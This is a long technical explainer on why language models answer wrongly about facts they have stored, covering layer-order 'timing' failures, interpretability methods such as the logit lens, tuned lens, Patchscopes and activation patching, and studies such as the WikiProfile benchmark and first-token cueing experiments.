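# When a language model has the knowledge but computes the answer in the wrong order

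## How a language model computes an answer, and what counts as a timing failure

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer. Training on large amounts of text stores many facts in the network's numerical parameters, but a model can still answer wrongly about a fact it has stored. Some of these errors come from the order of the network's internal steps. One step may finish too late for another to use its result, or run before the network has received the relevant words.

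A language model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but name somebody else when given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The unstated middle item, here Lennon, is called the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected between 202 and 595 such failures for each of six open models, and in every case the model had both single facts right. Since the model has both facts, the failure must come from how it retrieves and combines them.

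### From tokens to an answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and a lookup table gives it a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smaller Llama models that Biran and colleagues examined have 32 layers, and the largest has 80. The vector for one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and one run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to select the next token.

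Every layer adds two updates to each hidden state. Write h(i, l) for the state at position i after layer l. Leaving out some rescaling, the step is

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a comes from attention, which gathers information from the states at other positions, giving each a weight. The term m comes from a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in the MLP parameters, though Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that attention parameters often encode links between a subject and its attributes as well (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023).

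Language models of this kind also apply a causal mask. For each position, the mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the scores become weights, so the weights of those later positions are exactly zero. Each position therefore draws only on itself and the positions before it.

### The scheduling rule

These pieces together fix a schedule. The state at position i after layer l depends only on states at positions up to i in layers below l:

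h(i, l) = F( h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1) )

Here F stands for the operations of layer l, and layer 0 holds the starting vectors. We can derive two limits by repeatedly using the rule to replace each state on the right with the states it depends on.

Each state is computed only from states at the same or earlier positions, so h(i, l) depends only on the starting vectors of tokens 1 to i. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the state at "spouse" is the same whichever song the sentence goes on to name. Similarly, when a question follows a long passage, the model computes every state of the passage without the question. Later positions can use those states but cannot update them to take the question into account.

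Each layer works from the output of the layer before it, so a result that first appears at layer m is available only to layers m + 1 and above, at the same position or later ones. Suppose a 32-layer model computes "Lennon" at layer 20, at the position of "Imagine". Twelve layers remain, but if the parameters that link Lennon to his spouse are in layer 10, they cannot act on that result in this forward pass, even at later positions. If a result first appears at the top layer, no hidden state at a later position can use it.

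Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that when a standard transformer generates text, it has already computed the higher-level states of earlier positions, but its lower layers do not use them. They built a variant in which every layer can use past states from all layers, and compared the two designs on synthetic tasks. One task gave the model 100 random moves on a small grid and asked for the final position. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the variant 100%. On a task that simulated short programs with three variables, the standard transformer scored 33.7% and the variant 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. Both tasks require a long chain of updates, and in a standard transformer each update has to happen at a higher layer than the one before.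 The experiments show this constraint in small models built for the purpose, but they did not measure how often it causes wrong answers about stored facts.

The rule exists so that training can process all positions of a text in parallel. This is possible because no state depends on a higher layer at an earlier position. Generation proceeds token by token anyway, so the restriction brings no benefit there, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*.

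Written reasoning can get around the second limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer. If the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers, every layer can use that fact in the next forward passes. This report calls such reasoning text "thinking" and a reply without it "direct answering". A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can perform a chain of computation up to 3,200 layers long. But Wang and colleagues note that a token carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, which is under 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, whereas a hidden state is a whole vector. Anything the model doesn't write down stays at the layer where it was computed. Wang and colleagues' design feeds the top hidden state back to the first layer together with the token. One-billion-parameter models trained this way match or approach standard models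 trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, which suggests that feeding back only the token makes standard models perform worse.

Larger models still face this limit, because depth grows much more slowly than parameter count. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bounds the longest chain of elementary operations in one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 operations for the model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so 27 times as many parameters gives only 2.6 times the depth. Using a closely related measure, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000 and only slow growth over recent years. Developers of closed models publish less, but OpenAI's chief scientist has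 said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Architectures that reuse their layers, such as looped transformers, can depart from this pattern.

### Tools for looking inside

Claims about which layer computes what rest on a handful of methods, and they support conclusions of different strength.

The logit lens treats a hidden state h from an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, using the model's own output matrix, W, to convert it into a probability for each token: softmax( LayerNorm(h) · W ). A clear reading shows that a word already has a high score at that layer, but a blank or strange reading shows little, because intermediate layers may represent the same content in a different format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on two models,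 BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words. Its average output differed from the model's final output by four to five bits in most layers, while a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

A tuned lens adds a trained correction to the logit lens. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues fitted a matrix A and a vector b, and applied the logit lens to Ah + b. They trained the correction to reproduce the model's final output, whether or not that output was correct, because a probe trained on correct answers may learn things the model itself never computes, or pick up features the model ignores. As a further check, they erased from the hidden states the directions on which the lens relied most, and this tended to change the model's own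 output disproportionately too. The tuned lens tracks the model's upcoming prediction, so it can miss content that a position holds for some other purpose, such as a bridge entity that a later position will use.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to describe its own hidden states. The method copies a hidden state from one prompt into a placeholder in another, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X", and lets the model continue. When the state is taken from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model describes first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The method often works in early layers where the logit lens fails. The second prompt contains nothing else from the first, so any information specific to the first prompt must have come through the copied state. But the layers that run after the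 copy can add facts. If a state encodes only "John Lennon" and the model writes about Yoko Ono, those later layers may have supplied her name.

Patching means copying a hidden state from one place or run into another and observing how the output changes. Because it is an intervention, it can establish causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two tests. Copying a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the behaviour needs it. In their toy circuit for the words "Nobel Peace", the first test identifies a single neuron, while the second also identifies the attention head and the word vectors that feed it. Restoring the behaviour does not rule out other routes to the same output, as *Causality is Key for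 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses. Patching one component at a time can also miss effects that depend on several components jointly. For idealised connections, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that this method misses 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of possible interactions with two sites, and 71.4% with five.

Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another at chosen layers by setting the attention mask between them to minus infinity. Geva and colleagues applied it to about 1,200 correctly answered queries in each of two models, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words lowered the probability by 35–45%,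 in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. A large drop shows that the model needed the direct connection at those layers, but a small drop is ambiguous because the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer or may travel through a third position.

None of the three reading methods (the two lenses and Patchscopes) shows by itself that the model uses what the experimenter can read. Biran and colleagues found that, among two-fact queries the models answered wrongly, Patchscopes decoded the correct final answer from the last position in 33–65% of cases, depending on the model. These figures may overstate how often the answer was already there, because a case counted as a success if any of three sampled continuations from any pairing of layers named the answer, and the layers after the copy may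 have completed the lookup. Still, a model could answer wrongly even when the correct answer was readable. In their survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) say of the whole field that correlational analysis proves that information is present, but only an intervention can show that it drives the output.

### Missing knowledge, access failure and timing failure

A fact counts as stored, or encoded, if the model can reproduce it under some favourable condition without being given the answer. Otherwise, the knowledge is missing. If no training text ever mentioned the spouse of a certain village mayor, the model will fail to recall the name however the question is worded and however long the model thinks. Testers can infer that knowledge is missing only from repeated failure. Another wording might still succeed, so this conclusion stays provisional, unlike the conclusion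 that a fact is stored.

An access failure is a wrong answer about a stored fact. For example, a model might correctly name Yoko Ono when asked for John Lennon's spouse, but name somebody else when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If adding the sentence "John Lennon performed Imagine" to the prompt corrects the answer, that confirms the model has stored the second fact, that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. It doesn't show what caused the original error, because the added sentence supplies the bridge entity, Lennon.

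A timing failure is an access failure that disappears when a computation happens at a different layer or position, with no information added. "Timing" means the order of computation across layers and positions, so running the same model on a faster chip doesn't fix the mistake. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) calls such errors "race conditions," an engineering term for cases where processes run in parallel and the result is right only if one finishes before another uses its output.

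Back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, within the same prompt. The Imagine query is an example of a timing failure if this makes the model answer Yoko Ono. The copied state contains only what the model had already computed, but it passes through some layers a second time, so the repair might come from extra computation rather than better order. Lepori and colleagues tested this for a related error, the misreading of ambiguous words such as "bank". They removed the extra processing by holding the copied state fixed through all the layers in between, and accuracy rose by a similar amount. Thinking makes the two factors harder to separate, because it returns results to the first layer and also adds a full forward pass for every token. A right answer after thinking is therefore good evidence that the model had stored the facts, but much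 weaker evidence that order alone had caused the failure.

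## How many wrong answers concern facts the model has stored

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between wrong answers where the model lacks the fact and those where it has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, WikiProfile, to count the two separately. Two later studies took questions that models had already answered wrongly, supplied the first token or letter of the correct answer, and counted how often the models could then finish it.

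### The WikiProfile benchmark

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored this fact. Both begin with the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to where Paterson's name would appear. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the missing name. The median passage is 100 words long, and the passages do not contain the answer.

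Four more questions are given without the passage. Two ask which bassist formed the band with the former members of Friends Again, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with them. In each pair, one question is worded closely to Wikipedia and the other uses everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues put 13 models through all ten questions, both in direct answering and with thinking. They collected eight answers per question each time, about 4.5 million in total, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. If c answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the score is

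g(q) = c / (c + i)

and the model passes the question if g(q) is above 0.5. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four of the questions that come without the passage. The two rules differ on purpose. A single success is enough to show that the fact is stored, whereas dependable recall should survive a change of wording or direction. The encoding test allows no thinking, because a model that thinks might derive the answer from other facts.

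These definitions sort every fact into one of five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model cannot supply Paterson's name even with the article's opening in front of it, and it does not pass all four questions with thinking either.
- **Recall failure:** the model completes the article correctly but misses at least one of the four questions, even with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** the model completes the article and passes all four questions in direct answering.
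- **Recall with thinking:** the model completes the article but passes all four questions only if it thinks first.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails both passage questions but passes the other four with thinking, perhaps by working out the answer from what it has stored about Glasgow bands of the 1980s.

In both the recall failure and recall with thinking profiles, the model fails to access the fact when it answers directly. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

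| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models when the study appeared, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. When answering directly, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2, a newer model, encoded 92% of the facts. Of the facts it failed on even with thinking, it had encoded 72%. That share was 87% for Gemini 3 Pro and 13% for the smallest Gemma model. Most wrong answers to such questions therefore concern stored facts in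 a strong model, but missing facts in a very small one.

Across the four Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling adds stored facts but does not necessarily improve access to them. However, direct recall as a share of the facts each model had encoded rose from about 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and 47% in successively larger ones, so access may have improved with size. The larger models had more recall failures partly because they had stored many more facts.

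A model's access to a stored fact also depends on how well known the fact is. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages, using views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models, including all the strongest. Earlier work usually attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of capacity to store them.

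### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules

Passing at least one of two questions is much easier than passing all of four others, so some gap between encoding and knowledge would appear even if every question were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each question 90% of the time, with or without the passage, and that its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of the two passage questions for 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four of the others for only 66% (0.9⁴). These rules alone would then produce a gap of 33 points, almost exactly the gap between what GPT-5 encoded and what it knew in direct answering.

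Real results are not independent, because a model that misses one version of a question will often miss the other, and this makes the artificial gap smaller. The study's data allow a partial check. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on the two direct questions alone, against about 65% on all four, so about half of the apparent access failures disappear when the reversed questions are left out. The remaining failures amount to about 16% of all the facts, still more than three times the 5% that GPT-5 had not encoded. Most of a strong model's errors therefore still concern stored facts, but the size of the problem depends heavily on how much a model must get right for a fact to count as known.

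The comparison of popular and rare facts needs the same caution. Under the independence assumption, a model that passes all four questions for 84.6% of facts passes each one about 96% of the time, and a model at 63.3% passes each about 89% of the time. A difference of 7 points per question becomes 21 points when all four must be passed, but would become about one point under the "at least one of two" rule. Rare facts are harder to recall, but comparing 21 points directly with 5 exaggerates how much worse recall is than storage.

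A second objection is that the passage may not only help the model retrieve a stored fact but also contain enough evidence to work the answer out. The article on Love and Money, for example, names the other three founders, and a model might infer the fourth from what it has stored about musicians who played with them. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such cases when they built the benchmark. Their instructions ruled out answers that follow from the text, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. They also ran automated checks for ambiguity and guessability, which kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers, and drew the final set from those.

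The one-billion-parameter Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts when it had the same passages, which also suggests that the answers were not easy to infer. But a larger model can draw inferences that a small one cannot, so GPT-5 might still have inferred some of them. A more direct test would use passages about events that happened after a model's training data ended, because the model would have to infer any answers it got right.

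Calderon and colleagues also raised the passing score as far as 0.99, which in practice requires every gradable answer to be correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up an even larger share of the errors. Gemini 3 Pro's share of known facts stayed between 72% and 74% under three ways of handling ungradable answers. A second grader, GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Resampling showed that eight answers per question are enough to estimate the share of facts that pass a question to within about half a point. They also reviewed 237 facts by hand because four strong models had all failed at least one of the questions, and removed 43 faulty ones. These checks make it unlikely that noise or grading errors explain the gap, but none of them relaxes the "all four" rule or measures how often a model infers the answer from the passage.

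The tested facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they select training text, so the encoding rates of 95–98% may not hold for facts from a company's records or a specialist journal.

### Supplying the start of the answer

People sometimes can't produce a word they are sure they know. In this tip-of-the-tongue state, they can often recognise the word or guess its first letter, and hearing its first sound can help them recall it. Two studies from late 2026 ran equivalent tests on language models.

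In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply as a cue and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English trivia and search questions, excluding questions with single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. The share did not shrink in the largest models; it was 46% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 47% for the version with 70 billion.

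Starting the reply for the model does not by itself improve accuracy. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 23 points on average. In the two Llama 3.1 models, starting with the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A general opening, "Given the question, my answer is", changed the smaller Llama model's accuracy by less than one point.

The correct first token can also help a model guess, however. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may answer Paris without having stored the fact. To separate guessing from recognition, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and ran each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. A question about Paris might receive "P" in one run and the "L" of London in another. They chose pairs in which the model had given the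 two tokens similar probabilities beforehand, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the correct token with more confidence than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The models therefore have some information that links the question to the right answer, but the preference is modest, and many of the corrected answers may still be informed guesses.

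Thinking offers another comparison, because it supplies no part of the answer. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 answers with written reasoning and counted an error as recoverable if at least one was right. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, 77% of the errors that the cue corrected were recoverable, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat such recovery as a sign of encoded knowledge and attribute the criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but WikiProfile's encoding test excludes thinking and requires a majority of correct answers. Requiring only one correct answer in 16 is a much weaker test, which a model can pass with a lucky guess.

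Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested words instead of facts. They gave six open models 2,406 English and Chinese definitions and asked for the word each one defined. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts. Qwen 2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times when asked for the word for a country managing its foreign relations without consulting others. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", the model answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never gave that answer in 20 new attempts without the hint.

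That second round of attempts is needed as a control because a model that fails 21 times may still succeed on a later try. Across all six models, another 20 attempts recovered 11.2% of the English words without a hint and 61.6% with the correct first letter. For Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the figures were 4.5% and 34.3%. A wrong letter or character lowered recovery to 4.8% for English and 1.3% for Chinese, below the rates without a hint. Even when two automated judges agreed that an English definition fits only one word, the correct letter added 53 percentage points, so the hint does more than help the model choose between synonyms.

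Xia and colleagues also tested whether a first letter could lead four of the models to produce other words. When they supplied the first letters or characters of invented words, the models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. They then supplied the first letter of a real word that almost fits the definition. The models sometimes gave that word, but in English they gave the correct word two to three times as often when given its first letter. These tests don't settle whether the letter helps the model retrieve a word it already associates with the definition, or whether the model searches its vocabulary for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. A comparison with equally well-fitting alternatives favoured the correct word in English, which is some evidence for retrieval, but it covered only 44 items and showed no such preference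 in Chinese.

Thinking without any hint recovered many failures of the same kind. With five attempts each, it added 31 points over a plain retry in English and 6 in Chinese. The models' own reports were of little use, since models given the option to say they knew a word but could not retrieve it did so about equally often whether or not they could pick the word out of four options.

These results may not carry over to facts. When Xia and colleagues applied the same procedure to 300 items other than word definitions, including arithmetic, the hint recovered only 2.0%, compared with 63% for English words. Sok and colleagues did find a large effect on factual questions, but their test was easier to pass. They counted an error after one wrong answer instead of 21, and the first token they supplied averaged more than three characters for English answers. They also placed that token at the start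 of the reply, whereas Xia and colleagues gave the letter as a hint in the prompt.

### Possible causes of the failures

None of the repairs in these three studies can show that timing caused a failure, because WikiProfile's passages add about 100 words of context, the cues add part of the answer, and thinking adds forward passes.

Some evidence suggests causes other than timing. In about two-fifths of the two Llama 3.1 models' errors, the correct opening was among the leading candidates for the first token. In these cases, the model had computed something that favoured the right answer by the last layer, but a wrong answer scored higher. Sok and colleagues also tried to find the right opening without access to the answer. They had the smaller model try 36 first characters and kept the continuation in which it was most confident. This helped little, because the model was usually more confident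 in its original wrong answer. Competition between answers would explain both findings, but the first could also occur if a correct result arrives late and has few layers left to raise its score.

The effect of popularity is also hard to attribute to layer order alone, since popular and rare facts pass through the same layers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models retrieve a fact less reliably when a question differs from the text in which they learned it. Timing could be the cause only if the model looked up rare facts at later layers than popular ones, which the study did not measure.

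WikiProfile's questions also differ from the "Imagine" example because each requires only a single fact, with no bridge entity to find first. The model might still interpret a description such as "three guys from Friends Again" too late to use it, but a test that records only the final answer cannot detect that. Sok and colleagues place the failure at the first token of the answer, which identifies the forward pass but not the layer. To show that timing is responsible, researchers would have to examine what happens inside that pass, for example by back-patching.

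## When a stored fact becomes readable inside the layers

The simplest case for timing recall inside a forward pass is a question about one fact, with no bridge entity to find. Even for such a question, the model takes several steps to reach the answer, and each step uses layers.

### How a model recalls a single fact

Geva and colleagues traced these steps in the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, using queries that the models answered correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model first gathers information about the subject at the last token of its name, the earliest position that can draw on the whole name. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens that the logit lens scored highest at this position were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Most of this information comes from the early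 MLP layers. Switching off ten of them cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

The words "is owned by" carry the relation to the last position, where the answer has to appear. Attention from that position then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention is extracting it from among many candidates.

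Attention can select the answer only after the model has gathered much of its information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers subject states copied from early layers, attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often. Reading the subject too early can therefore prevent recall, but this experiment forced the early reading, so it doesn't show how often that happens in normal use.

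The layers that recall facts differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) located recall mainly in early MLP layers for most GPT models and Llama 3.1 8B, but found that early attention layers play a central role in most Qwen models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some attention heads raise the scores of answers of the right type without using the subject. For a question about a country's capital, such a head would favour many capital cities. This explains why plausible wrong answers rank near the top, and the model could output one of them if the correct attribute arrives weakly or late.

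Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and found that the first token of a multi-token answer takes the most layers on average. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", for example, "New" would need more layers than "York" or "City". This fits the tip-of-the-tongue experiments, in which supplying only the first token corrected many errors.

### Storing more facts can delay recall

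A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. Every loop can use all the facts stored in the block, so if a fact becomes readable only in a late loop, the reason cannot be that the layers storing it come late.

In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on synthetic biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. Each biography listed a birth city, university, employer, major and birth date. These values were random, so a model could not infer them from the name alone. The main models had a block of 11 layers that ran either four or eight times, and the training loss depended only on the output of the last loop.

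To measure how much of a fact is readable after loop t, they used

M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

H₀ is the uncertainty before anything is read, which is log₂ K for an attribute with K equally likely values. With 200 possible birth cities, H₀ = log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. CE(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a readout of the hidden state assigns to the right city. M is the difference, H₀ − CE(t). If p is always 1/200, the same as a uniform guess, CE is 7.64 bits and M is zero. If p is always 1/2, CE is 1 bit and M is 6.64 bits. If p is always 1, M is the full 7.64 bits. M is negative when the readout does worse than a uniform guess on average, so if p is always 1/1,000, M is −2.32 bits.

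Massoli and colleagues read out the answers with a lens fitted separately for each loop. Unlike the standard tuned lens, it was trained to predict the correct answers, so it might have memorised facts instead of reading them from the model. They therefore fitted it on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35%, whose biographies were in the model's training data but not the lens's. For the remaining 5%, who were in neither set of training data, the lens did worse than a uniform guess at every loop. The facts it reads about people in the test group must therefore come from the model.

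The table shows how many loops the models took to reach 95% of their final score, averaged over the five attributes. Fractions of a loop come from interpolation.

| People in the training data | Four-loop models | Eight-loop models | Final readable bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 loops (50% of the budget) | 3.86 loops (48%) | 8.93 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 loops (74%) | 5.53 loops (69%) | 8.93 |
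| 100,000 | 3.77 loops (94%) | 6.73 loops (84%) | 8.93 |

The more facts a model had stored, the later in its layers they became readable. But the final score was close to the maximum of 9.32 bits in every case, so a test of the final output would miss the delay. Despite these high scores, the models gave exactly the right answer only about 80% of the time at full depth.

The time needed for the computation doesn't fully explain the delay. With 100,000 people, the eight-loop models took 6.73 loops to reach a level that the four-loop models, with a block of the same size, reached in 3.77. Massoli and colleagues then trained further models with a loss at every loop and a separate output normalisation for each loop. In all eight configurations, almost everything was readable through the lens after the first loop, and the final score changed by less than 0.011 bits. So the schedule is at least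 partly learned. A loss on the last loop alone doesn't reward earlier recall. The experiment changed the loss and the output normalisation together, so it can't separate their effects, and it had only one run per configuration.

Part of the early information is in a form that the model's output layer can't use. With 20,000 people, the lens reached the 95% mark 0.6 to 0.9 loops before the output layer did. With 100,000, its lead was only 0.1 to 0.2 loops, so a difference in format explains little of the delay at the highest load. The output layer could also be overconfident early on. When Massoli and colleagues stopped the 100,000-person models as soon as their average confidence reached 50%, they ran for only 1.2 to 1.3 loops, and at most 4% of their answers were right.

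Small ordinary transformers showed a similar delay. As the number of people rose, single-pass models with 11 layers reached half of their final score later, at 65%, 83% and then 92% of their depth. Models of the same width with 44 or 88 layers reached half of their final score at 81–88% of their depth, and going from 50,000 to 100,000 people did not delay this further. The deeper models have about four and eight times as many parameters, so the delay may depend on the number of facts per parameter rather than on the number of facts alone.

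These models are all tiny and trained on synthetic text, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. When a question asks for one fact, late recall need not cause an error, as long as the model recalls the fact before producing its output. Late recall matters more when another step has to use the fact, as in a two-fact question.

### Answers that never form, form too late or lose to another answer

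When a model gives a wrong answer about a stored fact, the right answer may never have formed at the last position, may have formed too late for the remaining layers to raise it above competing answers, or may have formed early enough but then been overridden. Late formation is the most obvious candidate for a timing failure, but an answer can also fail to form because an earlier step, such as gathering information about the subject, finished too late.

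Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, reported that most factual answers appear abruptly at the last layer, and called this "late crystallization". The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. For each question, Gao looked for the first layer at which the first token of the reference answer entered the logit lens's top ten. The share of correct answers that did not enter the top ten at any intermediate layer ranged from 26.8% for Mistral 7B to 93.4% for Pythia 6.9B. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 85.9% with the logit lens and 85.7% with a tuned lens.

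These percentages combine answers that appeared at the last layer with answers that never appeared, so they don't show that the answers formed late. Gao tracked the reference answer whether or not the model would have given it, and on a multiple-choice version of the test, three of the models chose correctly only 19–22% of the time. On a control task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, Pythia and Gemma scored 100% "late" because they could not do the task, so Gao excluded them from the comparison.

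Among the models that could do the sentiment task, Qwen gave only 0.5% of its sentiment answers late, compared with 84.9% of its factual answers. Gao concludes that late crystallization is specific to factual recall. But Gupta and colleagues found that in tasks like this, models move all the valid labels into the top ranks within the first half of their layers, before choosing between them. "Positive" and "negative" can therefore both enter the top ten early, whichever is right, while a factual answer competes with the whole vocabulary.

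Factual answers also seem to form earlier when they are compared with only a few options, so how late an answer appears depends heavily on the alternatives. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tracked only the option labels in multiple-choice questions. In four models, the ranking of the labels settled abruptly at about 56–80% of the depth. On commonsense questions, Qwen's accuracy jumped from 26%, about chance, to 87% across a single layer and ended at 86%.

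Gao found that the share of late or absent answers in Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 85.9% to 37.3% after instruction tuning. The tuned model may recall facts earlier, or it may just start its answers with the expected word more often.

An older experiment is better suited to separating the three patterns because it compared right and wrong answers about the same fact. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) asked Llama 2 7B Chat about each fact in several wordings and kept the facts that the model got right with one wording and wrong with another, so all the failures were access failures. The correct token ranked first at an intermediate layer in about 78% of cases when the output was right and about 31% when it was wrong. It ranked in the top five in 93% and 57% of cases, respectively.

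In many of the failures, the right answer never came close to ranking first. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information", and the probability of the right answer stayed low at every layer. In the 31%, by contrast, the right answer became readable in the intermediate layers, but the model output something else. About 22% of the successful answers had not ranked first before the output either, so a low rank in the intermediate layers does not by itself mean that recall has failed.

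Jiang and colleagues found that successfully recalled answers usually emerged around layer 20 of 32. When recall failed, the last MLP layers pushed the right answer down and the wrong one up. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also traces errors to the stage where a model retrieves and ranks candidates, and attributes them to poor selection rather than missing knowledge.

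Other evidence of overriding comes from outside factual recall. In one of the multiple-choice tests, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% at layer 23 to 32% at the output, though that is only nine questions out of 100, and accuracy usually rose over the last layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when models count the letters in a word, a classifier can read the correct count from their hidden states, but the final MLP layer lowers the probability of that count.

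Removing the component that produces a wrong answer doesn't always restore the right one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined models counting repeated items in a list and traced each wrong count to one MLP layer 85–93% of the way through the network. In one model, switching off a layer involved in the error changed the answer from 8 to 16 on longer lists but never produced the correct 10. In Llama 3.2 3B, a similar intervention moved the output towards the right count.

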